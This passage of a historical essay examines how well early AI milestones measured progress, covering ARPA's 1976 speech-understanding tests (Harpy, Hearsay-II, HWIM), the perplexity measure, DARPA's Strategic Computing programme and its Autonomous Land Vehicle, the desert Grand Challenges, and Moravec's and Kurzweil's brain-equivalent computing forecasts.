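Carnegie-Mellon's Harpy took this idea furthest. The team had already built two other systems. Hearsay-I, from 1972, had separate modules for sound, grammar and meaning, which proposed and tested guesses about the sentence. Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated in 1974, put all its knowledge into one network of states, with a probability for each move from one state to the next, and searched every path through it. According to Reddy, Hearsay-I got 69 per cent of sentences wrong over a wide range of tasks and Dragon 51 per cent, but Dragon was five to ten times slower. Bruce Lowerre analysed which design choices caused these differences, and his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, describes the system that resulted. Harpy used a network like Dragon's, without the transition probabilities, and searched only a few of the best paths.

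Erman and colleagues explain the network with a toy grammar that permits six sentences:

- Please help me.
- Please help us.
- Please show me everything.
- Please show me something.
- Please show us everything.
- Please show us something.

A program called the compiler first turns the grammar into a network of words. "Please" leads to "help" or "show", and each leads to "me" or "us". The compiler then replaces each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations, and adjusts the places where words meet, because people run words together. Every path from start to finish then represents the sounds of one permitted sentence. For the 1,011-word language of the real system, the network had 15,000 nodes, and compiling it took 13 hours on a PDP-10 mainframe.

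Harpy recognises a sentence by beam search. It divides the recording into short segments, goes through them from left to right, and scores each path through its network on how well the path's sounds have matched so far. At each segment it drops every path whose score is more than a fixed amount below the best. Suppose that amount is 10 points, and "please help" has 90 points and "please show" has 84. Harpy keeps both and continues scoring them. If "please show" had only 70 points, Harpy would drop it and never return to it. The program keeps more paths, and so runs more slowly, when several have similar scores. It typically has to match only about 3 per cent of the nodes in its network.

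Beam search can drop the correct path if a speaker mumbles an early word. Harpy's engineers could reduce this risk by setting a generous threshold, because they had done most of the work in advance and each extra path took little computation. Hearsay-II had to discard alternatives sooner. Its modules posted guesses on a shared data structure called the blackboard, and a scheduler chose which guess to develop next. BBN's HWIM (short for "Hear What I Mean") worked in a broadly similar way, and one of its search strategies guaranteed that the first complete sentence it found was the best-scoring one it could find. Hearsay-II and HWIM both spent much of their computation on deciding what to do next.

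### The results of 1976

Erman and colleagues reproduce Wayne Lea's comparison of the final systems. Lea had worked on the programme at Sperry Univac. The branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allows next. The fourth system came from the System Development Corporation (SDC).

| System | Task | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Test sentences | Speakers | Semantic error | Million instructions per second of speech |
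|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Document retrieval | 1,011 | 33 | 184 | 5 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | Document retrieval | 1,011 | 33 and 46 | 22 | 1 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | Travel planning | 1,097 | 196 | 124 | 3 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | Data retrieval | 1,000 | 105 | 54 | 1 | 76% | 92 |
| Specification | Highly constrained | 1,000 | None given | None given | "Many" | Under 10% | About 300 |

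Harpy's error rate was half the permitted maximum, and it used less than a tenth of the permitted computing. The low error rate is unlikely to be luck. Harpy got about nine of 184 sentences wrong, or 5 per cent, and a system with a true error rate of 10 per cent would make so few mistakes only about once in a hundred tests.

Hearsay-II's score is much less reliable. Its 9 per cent error rate represents two mistakes in 22 sentences, and a third mistake would have raised it to 14 per cent. Reddy gives 16 per cent for the same grammar on about 100 sentences, although these came from the team's training data.

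HWIM and SDC's system fell far short of the target, and HWIM also exceeded the computing budget. Test conditions differed between the sites. Carnegie-Mellon had the advantage of 20 training sentences from each speaker, whereas BBN and SDC used none, but it ran its tests in a noisy room full of computer terminals, which was harder than the quiet room in the specification. Erman and colleagues add that none of the systems was mature and that Harpy had received far more debugging and tuning than the others. SRI's system isn't in the comparison because its researchers had run it only with a simulated word recogniser.

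### How much the grammar helped

The tests differed most in their languages. At an average point in a sentence, Harpy had to choose among 33 words and HWIM among 196. Only Harpy and Hearsay-II were given the same test, so the table can't show how much of HWIM's error came from its design rather than its language. SDC's system did worse than HWIM on a language with a lower branching factor, so language can't fully explain the differences in error.

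Hearsay-II gives better evidence because its builders tested the same system with different grammars and vocabularies. When they loosened the grammar and kept the same 1,011 words, its semantic error rose from 9 to 26 per cent. In another experiment they varied the vocabulary as well, testing 34 sentences each time. With a tight grammar, the system made two mistakes (5.9 per cent) with 250 words and four (11.8 per cent) with 1,011 words. With a looser grammar and 250 words, it made seven (20.6 per cent). These samples are small, but they suggest that loosening the grammar raised Hearsay-II's error rate more than quadrupling its vocabulary did.

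A contractor could therefore meet the pass mark either by building a better recogniser or by restricting what people were allowed to say. The specification explicitly permitted an easy language, and Woods described such restrictions as a reasonable first step, but there was no credit for attempting a harder one. BBN attempted one and failed by the official measure. Anyone told only that Harpy could understand 1,000 words with 5 per cent error would also have overestimated it, because its users could not combine those words freely, as someone who knows 1,000 words of a language can.

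### Perplexity

In 1977 Frederick Jelinek and his colleagues proposed perplexity as a measure of how difficult a language is to recognise. They used counterexamples to argue that vocabulary size and branching factor are both inadequate measures.

A language can have a high average branching factor even if a program has to identify only one word in each sentence. For example, every sentence might have five words, with the first four always the same and the fifth any of 1,000 surnames. The numbers of permitted words at the five positions are then 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1,000, so the average branching factor is about 201, slightly higher than HWIM's. Real grammars can also be uneven. Hearsay-II's grammar allowed 292 words after an opening "are", but only one or two at some later points.

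Perplexity replaces this average with one based on probabilities. If a language model, which may be a grammar with a probability attached to each choice, gives a text of *n* words the probability *P*, then

perplexity = *P*^(−1/*n*).

*Perplexity*, a short university note, explains that a perplexity of *k* means each word is as hard to guess, on average, as a choice among *k* equally likely words. The surname language gives each sentence a probability of 1/1,000, so its perplexity is 1,000^(1/5), or about 4. In Harpy's toy grammar, "please show me everything" involves no choice at the first word and a choice of two at each of the other three. If the options are equally likely, the sentence has a probability of 1/8 and a perplexity of 8^(1/4), or about 1.7, in a language with seven words.

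The measure changes the ranking of real tasks. Jelinek's team compared the Carnegie-Mellon language with two that IBM used:

| Task | Vocabulary | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie-Mellon document retrieval | 1,011 | 6.41 |
| IBM "Raleigh" | 250 | 7.74 |
| IBM "Lasers" | 1,000 | 21.11 |

Carnegie-Mellon's language has four times as many words as the Raleigh language, but by this measure it is slightly easier. A string of random digits has a perplexity of 10, because each word is one of ten. *Formal definition*, a page from the 1997 EAGLES language-engineering handbook, makes the same comparison and concludes that the constraints on Harpy and Hearsay made their task easier than recognising digits. At the Carnegie-Mellon language's perplexity of 6.41, recognising a seven-word question is equivalent to choosing among about 440,000 equally likely possibilities, compared with ten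 million for a seven-digit telephone number.

Perplexity has weaknesses too, as its inventors acknowledged. It ignores how similar the words sound, so a choice between "a" and "the" counts the same as a choice between "Feigenbaum" and "Newborn". *Performance vs. Perplexity*, a set of figures for later speech tests, warns that confusions between similar-sounding words often matter most. It also lists a later 1,000-word test with a perplexity of 60, nine times Harpy's figure, which gives some idea of how much harder ARPA could have made the task without enlarging the vocabulary.

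### Did the programme succeed?

Reddy thought that it clearly had. He called it one of the few cases in AI research in which a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget. Erman and colleagues, who included Reddy, wrote more cautiously that Harpy was the only system that clearly met the specification, and that Hearsay-II came close. The EAGLES comparison with digits suggests that the systems did well because the task was easy.

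These judgements are compatible. Harpy comfortably met the specification that Newell's group had written, but the result is much weaker when judged against ARPA's original purpose of letting people give computers information by speaking. Harpy's perplexity of 6.41 assumes that users keep to its grammar. If they say something the grammar forbids, the model assigns it a probability of zero and the perplexity becomes infinite. Harpy's search could then only return whichever permitted sentence sounded closest. Reddy acknowledged this limitation, noting that Hearsay-II's designers, unlike Harpy's, wanted it to respond sensibly to sentences outside a predefined language.

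Passing the tests did not secure further funding either. In November 1975, ten months before the final demonstrations, Major Carlstrom of ARPA had told the workshop that the programme would end in another year. He said that funding was under strain and that the agency would probably struggle to maintain it at the same level. His office clearly expected to spend less whatever the tests showed. Carnegie-Mellon stopped active work on Hearsay-II at the end of 1976. Large-scale American funding for speech returned only in the 1980s, when, according to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, programme manager Charles Wayne organised it around shared evaluations.

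### What lasted

Erman and colleagues expected Hearsay-II's design to have the better future. They thought Harpy was excellent for simple, highly constrained languages, but doubted that its single network could hold more complex kinds of knowledge. They also worried about how large the network would grow, though they noted that memory and processing kept getting cheaper.

Harpy used beam search, which was for decades the most widely used technique in speech recognition for searching efficiently among possible sentences, according to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014). In this sense the 1976 test had some predictive validity, because the system that scored best used a method that later systems needed.

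The recognisers that eventually became useful were also built on probabilities, which Dragon's network had and Harpy's left out. In Jelinek's formulation, a recogniser given the sounds *A* chooses the words *W* that maximise *P*(*A*|*W*) × *P*(*W*). The first factor is how likely those words are to produce those sounds, and the second is how likely anyone is to say those words. Harpy's grammar only divided sentences into permitted and forbidden ones, but a statistical model can treat an odd sentence as unlikely and still recognise it if the sounds fit well enough. Engineers can also estimate the probabilities from recordings and text, so nobody has to write a grammar that anticipates every sentence. If ARPA had used its pass mark to choose which line of work to continue, it would have kept Harpy and discarded Dragon, which got half its sentences wrong.

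The result was a poor guide to when people would have usable speech recognition. In *The Use of Speech for Man-Computer Communication*, a RAND report for the agency, Turn (1974) expected the research to make talking to computers technically and economically feasible "in a few years". In 1976 Reddy predicted that it would be possible to build a connected-speech system for $20,000 within ten years. Huang and colleagues, including Reddy, concede that this took longer, although the systems eventually cost far less. They date real-time dictation with a practically unlimited vocabulary to the late 1990s, about twenty years after Harpy passed.

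Their list of what researchers lacked in 1976 helps to explain the delay. It includes methods for training statistical models, coping with noise and new speakers, and handling hesitant speech, as well as thousands of hours of recordings, trillions of words of text, and computers that could process them. The specification had avoided most of these problems because it covered only cooperative speakers in a quiet room. Harpy's other tests already showed how much such conditions mattered. On strings of digits, it got 2 per cent of words wrong when engineers had tuned it to the speaker, 7 per cent when 20 speakers shared one set of sound templates, and up to 11 per cent over the telephone.

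The pass predicted even less about broader ability. Researchers later applied Harpy's network to interpreting images, and Hearsay-II's blackboard to protein crystallography and planning. In each case people had to supply the knowledge for the new task, so the engineers' methods generalised, but neither program became competent at anything new. Recognising speech also turned out to need less general intelligence than researchers had supposed. Huang and colleagues recall that in the early 1970s researchers thought using knowledge of grammar and meaning might require major breakthroughs in AI, and many experts doubted that a model as simple as Dragon's could represent that knowledge. Recognisers based on such models became good enough to sell without those breakthroughs. Even a much harder pass mark, with an open vocabulary and any speaker, would therefore have been a weak test of progress towards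 general intelligence.

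## Staged milestones in DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

DARPA's Strategic Computing plan, issued in October 1983, set many dated milestones, most of which depended on one another. When it was still called ARPA, the agency had given its speech researchers a single performance target and deadline. The new programme was to produce better chips, build parallel computers from them, use those computers for vision, speech and reasoning, and combine these abilities in three military systems by the early 1990s. Researchers reached the milestones for speech and language, but the parts were rarely combined as planned, and in 1988 DARPA cancelled the best-known of the three systems, a driverless vehicle.

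### From applications down to chips

In the October 1983 plan, DARPA's planners chose three military applications and worked backwards, estimating which abilities each one needed, how fast a computer would have to be to supply them, and what chips that computer would require. They expected demanding applications to "pull" the research along, and the finished technology to then move in the opposite direction, from chips up to vehicles and cockpits.

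| Application | Intended task | Rules | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Cross 50 km of country at up to 60 km/h and report on what it finds | 6,500, applied at 7,000 a second | 10–100 billion instructions a second for vision |
| Pilot's Associate | Monitor the aircraft, advise on tactics and take spoken orders | Several thousand just to monitor basic flight systems | Rules applied perhaps 100 times faster than in 1983 |
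| Battle management for a carrier group | Forecast enemy moves, then propose and explain responses | 20,000 | 10 billion instructions a second, plus 1 billion for language |

The planners obtained rough figures for the vehicle by scaling up laboratory experiments. Elsewhere in the plan, they estimated that the vehicle would eventually need 1 trillion operations a second for vision. They called this a millionfold improvement on affordable computers, which ran at under 100 million, but those rates imply only an improvement of at least ten thousandfold. Even the budget for the first five years was about $600 million in the summary but about $500 million in the management chapter.

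The hardware targets were more definite. The planners wanted a signal processor that could perform 1 billion operations a second by 1986 and 1 trillion by the end of the decade. They also wanted general-purpose parallel computers with 1,000 processors, the number ICOT had chosen in Tokyo. The vehicle's computers had to fit into 6 to 15 cubic feet (at most about 0.4 cubic metres) and draw less than a kilowatt.

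A schedule like this is fragile even if every part is reasonable. Suppose an application needs five components, each with a 90 per cent chance of being ready on time. If the chances are independent, there is only a 59 per cent chance that all five will be ready on time, and someone still has to make them work together. The planners allowed for some of this risk. They expected to revise the list of applications, and planned to build six to eight prototype parallel machines and continue with two or three.

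In the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), a task force of outside advisers under the geneticist Joshua Lederberg endorsed using three specific applications to drive the research. Its members disagreed about when such applications could be ready and how useful driverless vehicles would be in combat. They also noted that laboratory work was far from military use. A typical demonstration used 100 rules and could take a day to respond, whereas a life-or-death application would need 10,000 rules and an answer within a second. They warned that acquiring those rules might cost more than everything else combined, including the hardware.

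### Milestones for sight, speech and language

Between the computers and the applications, the planners set milestones for each ability by fiscal year:

| Year | Vision | Speech | Written language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Recognise simple terrain and crude objects | 100 words from one known speaker in severe noise | Accept commands and database queries |
| 1988 | Match landmarks to a map in simple terrain | Sentences from a 1,000-word vocabulary in low noise, adapting to the speaker | Understand paragraph-length intelligence on air threats |
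| 1989 | – | 200 words of connected speech from any speaker in severe noise | – |
| 1990 | Recognise landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | – | Help a user plan through conversation |
| 1992 | Carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings | Sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary and any speaker, with natural grammar and moderate noise | – |
| 1993 | – | – | Support several planners, drawing on streams of text |

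The speech milestones specify vocabulary, speaker, grammar and noise but omit the error rate, which Newell's group had included in 1971. The cockpit target shrank from 500 words in Kahn's draft of May 1983, which gave no date, to 200 words in the version that gave one.

The milestones for vision have no numbers. Two people could easily disagree about whether a computer had recognised "crude objects" in "simple terrain", and nobody had a good measure of how well a machine understood a scene. A vehicle's speed and the distance it covered could be measured, and in the public demonstrations these became the measures of progress in vision.

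### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

Clint Kelly, the DARPA manager responsible for the vehicle, asked vision researchers what they could achieve by when, then raised the targets by about 20 per cent. The researchers objected, and according to Roland and Shiman, the two sides eventually agreed on a schedule that Kelly thought too easy and the researchers thought too hard. In August 1984 DARPA gave the main contract, worth $10.6 million, to the aerospace company Martin Marietta. DARPA then added a demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one originally planned.

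Martin Marietta's engineers put a large fibreglass shell on an eight-wheeled chassis and filled it with equipment they could buy immediately. A video camera sent pictures to an image processor, and a program from the University of Maryland traced the edges of the road. The software then calculated a list of points along the centre of the road, which the engineers called a scene model. The software checked each new scene model against earlier ones and plotted a path, and a control program steered the vehicle along it.

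| Date | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | About 1 km of mostly straight paved road, with blind driving allowed for up to a quarter of it | 1,016 m in 1,060 seconds, or 3.5 km/h; 870 m under visual control |
| November 1985 | Straights at up to 10 km/h, a sharp curve at 3 km/h, a T-junction and the return trip, with no blind driving | Passed, with erratic behaviour |
| June 1986 | Road following with an overhauled vision system | Went well enough for Kelly to repeat it for the press |
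| Summer 1987 | Open country, in tests by Hughes, a contractor | Drove around gullies, bushes and rocks on a route it had planned from a digital map |
| November 1987 | Road with plastic dustbins as obstacles | Averaged 14 km/h and reached 20 km/h; up to 8 km/h around the obstacles |

In May 1985 the vehicle produced 238 scene models, one every 4.5 seconds on average. At the planned 60 km/h, it would have travelled about 74 metres between scene models.

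DARPA claimed that Martin Marietta's vehicle was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous one. The 1983 plan had described a university robot that needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved along a corridor with obstacles. The planners estimated that walking pace would take about a thousand times as much computing power. Martin Marietta's vehicle took about a second per metre, nearly 900 times faster than the robot, using a commercial image processor and several circuit boards that were essentially personal computers. Most of the gain probably came from making the problem easier, since the vehicle only had to find the edges of an empty road, while the robot had to find its way around obstacles.

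Even this was harder than the engineers had expected. Shadows, patches of fresh asphalt and dirt tracked in by heavy vehicles all caused errors in the vision system, as did the low autumn sun glittering on pebbles. The Maryland researchers wrote several road-finding programs. The first worked in the laboratory, but on the test track its output sometimes showed the road folding back under itself. The second ran quickly but assumed that the ground was flat. The third handled hills but not curves, and the fourth handled both but was too slow for the vehicle's computers.

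### What a speed milestone measured

If a vehicle takes *t* seconds to process a scene and can rely on the result for *r* metres ahead, its highest safe speed is roughly *r*/*t*. Engineers can raise that speed by reducing *t* with a faster computer or a better program, or by increasing *r* by choosing a straighter, flatter and emptier road. If *t* is 4.5 seconds, a road that is predictable for 5 metres allows 4 km/h, while one that is predictable for 25 metres allows 20 km/h with the same camera, computer and program.

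A team could therefore meet a speed milestone without any progress on vision in general. Martin Marietta's engineers did make progress, rebuilding the vision software after 1985, installing better computers in 1987 and adding obstacles to the course. But the increase from 3.5 to 14 km/h doesn't show how well the vehicle would have driven anywhere else. One contractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so its engineers couldn't test it in a car park.

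The milestones also affected what research people did. The engineers made over 400 test runs in the two months before one demonstration, which left university researchers little time to try experimental programs on the vehicle. The emphasis on speed discouraged work that is best done slowly, such as finding good ways to divide an image into regions.

Carnegie Mellon researchers wanted their own vehicle, and in 1986 they began testing Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van. It moved at 10 centimetres a second, about one-fortieth of the average speed that Martin Marietta's vehicle reached the following year. Carnegie Mellon kept developing Navlab, and its successor drove at up to 62 miles (100 kilometres) per hour on the highway. The successor used neural networks, programs that learn from examples, an approach that Strategic Computing's managers had discounted. As with Harpy and Dragon, the system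 that scored better at the time was not the better guide to what would work later.

The day after the November 1987 demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met at the test site. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin Marietta's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He said the company spent much of its time looking for existing techniques to assemble for the next show. DARPA dropped the milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a test bed, but few used it. In April 1988 the agency cancelled the project, whose first phase had cost over $13 million. The Army, the intended customer, had shown little interest. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, and would make an easy target.

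### Why the parts did not come together

The schedule made it hard to use the new research in the vehicle. DARPA started the applications and the supporting research at the same time, but the research contracts took longer to arrange. Martin Marietta held its first demonstration in May 1985, while several vision contractors did not have contracts until August 1985 or 1986. The builders had to use existing technology, and once their system worked, replacing part of it with an untested program risked a public failure. Roland and Shiman conclude that the vehicle project stifled new technology instead of advancing it, and used up money that might have done more good in research.

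Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, saw the problem early and proposed in 1985 that in each field one contractor should combine everyone's work into a complete system and pass it to the application. Carnegie Mellon took on this job for vision. Its researchers found that programs from elsewhere were hard to combine and that programs designed in a laboratory often failed outdoors, so they ended up writing what they needed themselves. There were also simpler obstacles. Martin Marietta's computers did not run Unix, the operating system that academic researchers used, and for years the company had no connection to the ARPANET, the network over which researchers could have sent their programs.

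Some technology did reach the vehicle. Carnegie Mellon supplied software for planning paths and detecting obstacles, and in 1987 Martin Marietta installed Warp, a parallel computer from the architectures programme. By then the engineers had reorganised their software to make parts of it easier to exchange. DARPA withdrew its support within a year.

With expert systems, the component itself failed. DARPA paid two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to develop a general-purpose expert system that other contractors could fill with knowledge about any subject. Neither produced anything with the intended power and versatility. Application builders relied increasingly on single-domain software instead. Roland and Shiman judge that a general version was impossible with the understanding available then.

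### Speech and language

Speech recognition succeeded where vision did not. By the end of the programme, systems could recognise 10,000 words from any speaker in moderate noise, and contractors were building them into military applications. Roland and Shiman say that these results exceeded the plan's numerical targets, and that work on language understanding also beat its targets for vocabulary and errors.

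The speech researchers used the statistical approach that Jelinek had described, with one probability for the sounds and another for the words. "Right" and "write" sound the same, but "turn right" is more common than "turn write", so the program can use the word probabilities to choose between them. Researchers could improve both estimates with more data and faster computers, and they could test a recogniser without waiting for a vehicle or a cockpit. The vision researchers also got faster computers, but they lacked programs that could interpret the images.

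Speech recognition is therefore the best case for dated milestones, since the planners set a difficult target nine years ahead and researchers reached it. But success with one component is little evidence that the whole system will work, because recognising a pilot's question does not help if the expert system cannot answer it in time.

### The cockpit and the fleet

The Pilot's Associate consisted of five cooperating expert systems, which planned the mission, monitored the aircraft, assessed threats, suggested tactics and communicated with the pilot. The Air Force gave the contractors unusually loose instructions, which one of its scientists described as "almost philosophical". In a demonstration in March 1988, the system took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight.

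An adviser that runs six times too slowly is useless in combat, but faster hardware can fix that. If computers double in speed every eighteen months, they become six times faster in about four years. Faster hardware would not have stopped Martin Marietta's vehicle from mistaking a shadow for the edge of the road. The Pilot's Associate also had to give good advice. The planners of 1983 had proposed comparing pilots' performance with and without it on instrumented combat ranges, which would have tested this. The Air Force did not put the system into service, though the Army later flew a related one in an Apache helicopter.

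Battle management came closest to what Cooper had wanted. One part went aboard the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*. Another, at Pacific Fleet headquarters in Hawaii, was planned as five expert systems. One was to track the readiness of ships and help allocate them, and the others were to compare forces, simulate campaigns, write operational plans and help develop strategy. The developers set up a test room near the operational headquarters and fed it the same data the headquarters received. Naval officers used early versions and told the developers what to change.

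Roland and Shiman consider the system in Hawaii the most successful of the original applications, and the fleet used the test version as if it were a finished product. They attribute its success to close work with the users, who had set the requirements themselves. The Navy also shared the cost, whereas the Army had shown little interest in the vehicle. Their explanation does not include either of the 1983 plan's targets, 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second.

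### From machine intelligence to fast computers

By the time DARPA cancelled the vehicle, opinion in the agency had begun to turn against the programme's original design. Jack Schwartz, who took over the agency's computing office in November 1987, had judged that year that the general-purpose expert system was out of reach. The work on parallel computers, which Stephen Squires ran, had produced more. It supported the Connection Machine, whose largest version had 65,536 very simple processors, far more than the 1,000 the planners had asked for. Squires became acting head of the office in 1989 and director of its successor for computer systems in 1991.

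In the same year Congress passed the High-Performance Computing Act, which supported fast computers and networks, largely for science. DARPA's work on parallel machines continued as high-performance computing, and the name Strategic Computing fell out of use. Roland and Shiman call their chapter on these years "The Disappearance of Strategic Computing". The new aims were easier to measure and plan for. As at ICOT, the goals for computer speed outlasted those for what the computers would do.

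### Components and people

Many participants reject the idea that the programme failed, and Roland and Shiman found that most believed it had made a historic contribution to computing. Squires saw progress as the growth of a shared stock of technology, so a better component counted as progress even if the system it was meant for never worked. On this view, the applications mattered less than the speech recognisers, the parallel computers and the people who had learned to build them.

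ICOT's defenders had also pointed to the people it trained. A similar defence of DARPA's programme has some support from before its results were known. In 1983 its planners identified a shortage of specialists in AI and chip design, and listed more qualified teachers and graduate students as an important long-term effect. DARPA also held workshops that brought together university researchers and aerospace engineers, who had rarely worked together, and some of these relationships outlasted the programme.

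As with ICOT, this defence does little to justify the targets themselves, and the people DARPA trained might have learned more if they had spent less time preparing demonstrations. Components also differ in value, since a speech recogniser is useful by itself but a program that avoids obstacles on only one kind of road is worth little without the rest of the vehicle.

### The desert races

DARPA returned to driverless vehicles in the 1990s, this time with the Army's backing. In 2004 it tried a different kind of milestone, the Grand Challenge, which offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle completed a course through the Mojave Desert fastest. DARPA set no intermediate targets and did not specify how the vehicles should work.

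In March 2004 no vehicle finished the 142-mile (229-kilometre) course. The best, from Carnegie Mellon, covered about 7.4 miles (12 kilometres), or 5 per cent. In October 2005, with the prize doubled, five vehicles completed a 132-mile (212-kilometre) course, a result that extrapolating from the 2004 distance would not have predicted. Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours, at an average of about 31 km/h.

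The races give some support to the view that trained people were the main product of Strategic Computing. William "Red" Whittaker, whose laboratory at Carnegie Mellon had converted the van for Navlab, led the team that went furthest in 2004 and came second and third in 2005. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, later started the Google project that became Waymo, which now sells driverless rides in several American cities.

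### Wrong direction or wrong date?

The plan's accuracy varied by area. For speech, it was about right on both direction and date. The planners expected a 10,000-word system in 1992, and researchers had one by the time the programme ended in 1993.

The planned date for the vehicle was badly wrong. The planners scheduled reconnaissance in changing surroundings for 1992, but Stanley didn't cross the desert until thirteen years later. It travelled four times the planned 50 kilometres, though at about half the planned top speed, and its task was easier. The organisers gave every team a list of satellite-navigation points marking the route, so the vehicles didn't have to plan it from a map of the terrain. They also didn't have to identify and report targets.

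The planners' 1983 estimate of computing power was surprisingly accurate. Stanley carried six computers with 1.6-gigahertz processors. At about one instruction per cycle, they could execute roughly 10 billion instructions a second, the bottom of the range the planners had given for vision. But the planners had expected experts to write thousands of rules for navigation, whereas Stanley learned much of what it needed from data. As it drove, its laser scanners identified safe ground nearby, and its software used camera images of that ground to recognise similar ground further ahead.

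The planners were also wrong about how general the result would be. They expected the vehicle work to produce "a generic scene understanding capability" that could also guide cruise missiles and other weapons. By 1991 researchers at Carnegie Mellon had concluded that no single vision system could even handle every kind of road. Later vehicles became very good at driving, but this did not enable them to do other tasks.

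## Computing power measured against the brain

DARPA's planners estimated how fast a computer would have to be to drive a vehicle. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how fast one would have to be to match the whole human brain, then used the falling price of computing to forecast when people could afford such a machine. Computers reached that speed roughly when he predicted, but the first to do so were not noticeably more intelligent than slower ones.

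### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. He began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its function fairly well and robot-vision programs already did something similar. His calculation has four steps:

1. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain. Each carries a signal about an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image.
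2. The retina processes roughly ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
3. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

The fourth step is the weakest because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computation per cubic centimetre as the retina. Nobody had a program that could plan a holiday or follow an argument, so Moravec could not count the instructions such tasks require. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is unusually specialised, and that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons. Those ratios would reduce the estimate to between 1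 million and 10 million MIPS. But when Sandberg counted signals between groups of neurons, he got 10 billion MIPS. Moravec replied that volume is the better guide, because evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one that is twice as large.

Moravec also checked his figure against chess. IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess the machine was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. It played about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, and took this as support for his figure, but he had no independent estimate of that efficiency. If Deep Blue had needed ten times the speed to beat Kasparov, one-third might have seemed just as plausible.

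### Thirty years of forecasts

By 1998 Moravec had been making such estimates for over twenty years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how they changed:

| Date of forecast | Operations per second to match the brain | Machine | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, built in an Apollo-scale project for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
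| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, given the effort that went into weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | By about 2030 |

His 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, estimated that the brain was a million times more powerful than existing computers and argued that ten years would be enough to close the gap. In 2009 he expected home computers to take another 20 or 30 years to close it (Grace 2015, *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*).

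This is partly because his estimate for the brain rose a hundredfold, but the price he assumed changed much more, from a few billion dollars in 1974, within a government's budget, to $1,000 by 1998, within a household's. He had concluded that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to do the work of one person. Grace disagreed about the price, reasoning that a computer able to replace someone earning $50 an hour for three years would be worth about $1 million, and that someone would build it as soon as it cost that much. Changing only the price to hers brings the date forward by more than a decade.

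### When the hardware arrived

The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead counted connections between neurons. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, giving 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil argued that even large errors in this estimate would shift the date when computers match the brain by only a few years, because computing power grows exponentially. A thousandfold error would shift it by ten years if computers double in speed every year, and by twenty if they double every two years.

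Kurzweil (2005), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, halved the figure to 10^16 for a computer that reproduces what each region of the brain does. He thought simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take 10^19.

| Forecaster and speed | Machine | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 10^14 | Supercomputer | By about 2008 | IBM's Blue Gene/L passed it in 2005 |
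| Moravec, 10^14 | $1,000 computer | Before 2030 | About 1.3 × 10^14 by 2023 |
| Kurzweil, 2 × 10^16 | Supercomputer | By 2010 | China's Tianhe-2 passed it in 2013 |
| Kurzweil, 10^16 to 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 computer | Around 2023 | About 1.3 × 10^14 by 2023 |

In an interview, Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, Kurzweil said the latest machine on his own chart, a Google computer, performs 130 billion calculations a second per dollar, or 130 trillion for $1,000. That meets Moravec's target early but is only about one seventy-fifth of Kurzweil's lower target. The comparison is rough because Google's computer isn't a home computer and an instruction is not quite the same as an arithmetic operation. Even so, Moravec's hardware forecasts have held up well given how far ahead he made them.

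Forecasting what the computers would do was harder. In 2005, when Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 operations a second, the robot car Stanley crossed the desert with about one ten-thousandth of that computing power. A nuclear weapons laboratory owned Blue Gene/L and used it largely for physics. Moravec had expected supercomputers to be used for such work, so Blue Gene/L's failure to produce a thinking machine doesn't refute him. But by 2015, on Grace's figures, renting as much computing power as Moravec had estimated for the brain cost about $3 an hour. Researchers could easily afford that, and they still had nothing resembling human-level AI.

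Grace saw that if people were sure they had passed human-level hardware without anything happening, they could rule out that hardware was overwhelmingly important. They could not be sure, because other estimates were so much higher. In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had put the requirement at 10^18, 10^22 or 10^25 operations a second, depending on how much biological detail the computer had to reproduce. At 2015 prices, that meant between $100,000 and $1 trillion an hour. Because the range is so wide, someone who believes in brain-speed forecasts can always reply that the real threshold has not yet been reached.

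### What speed leaves out

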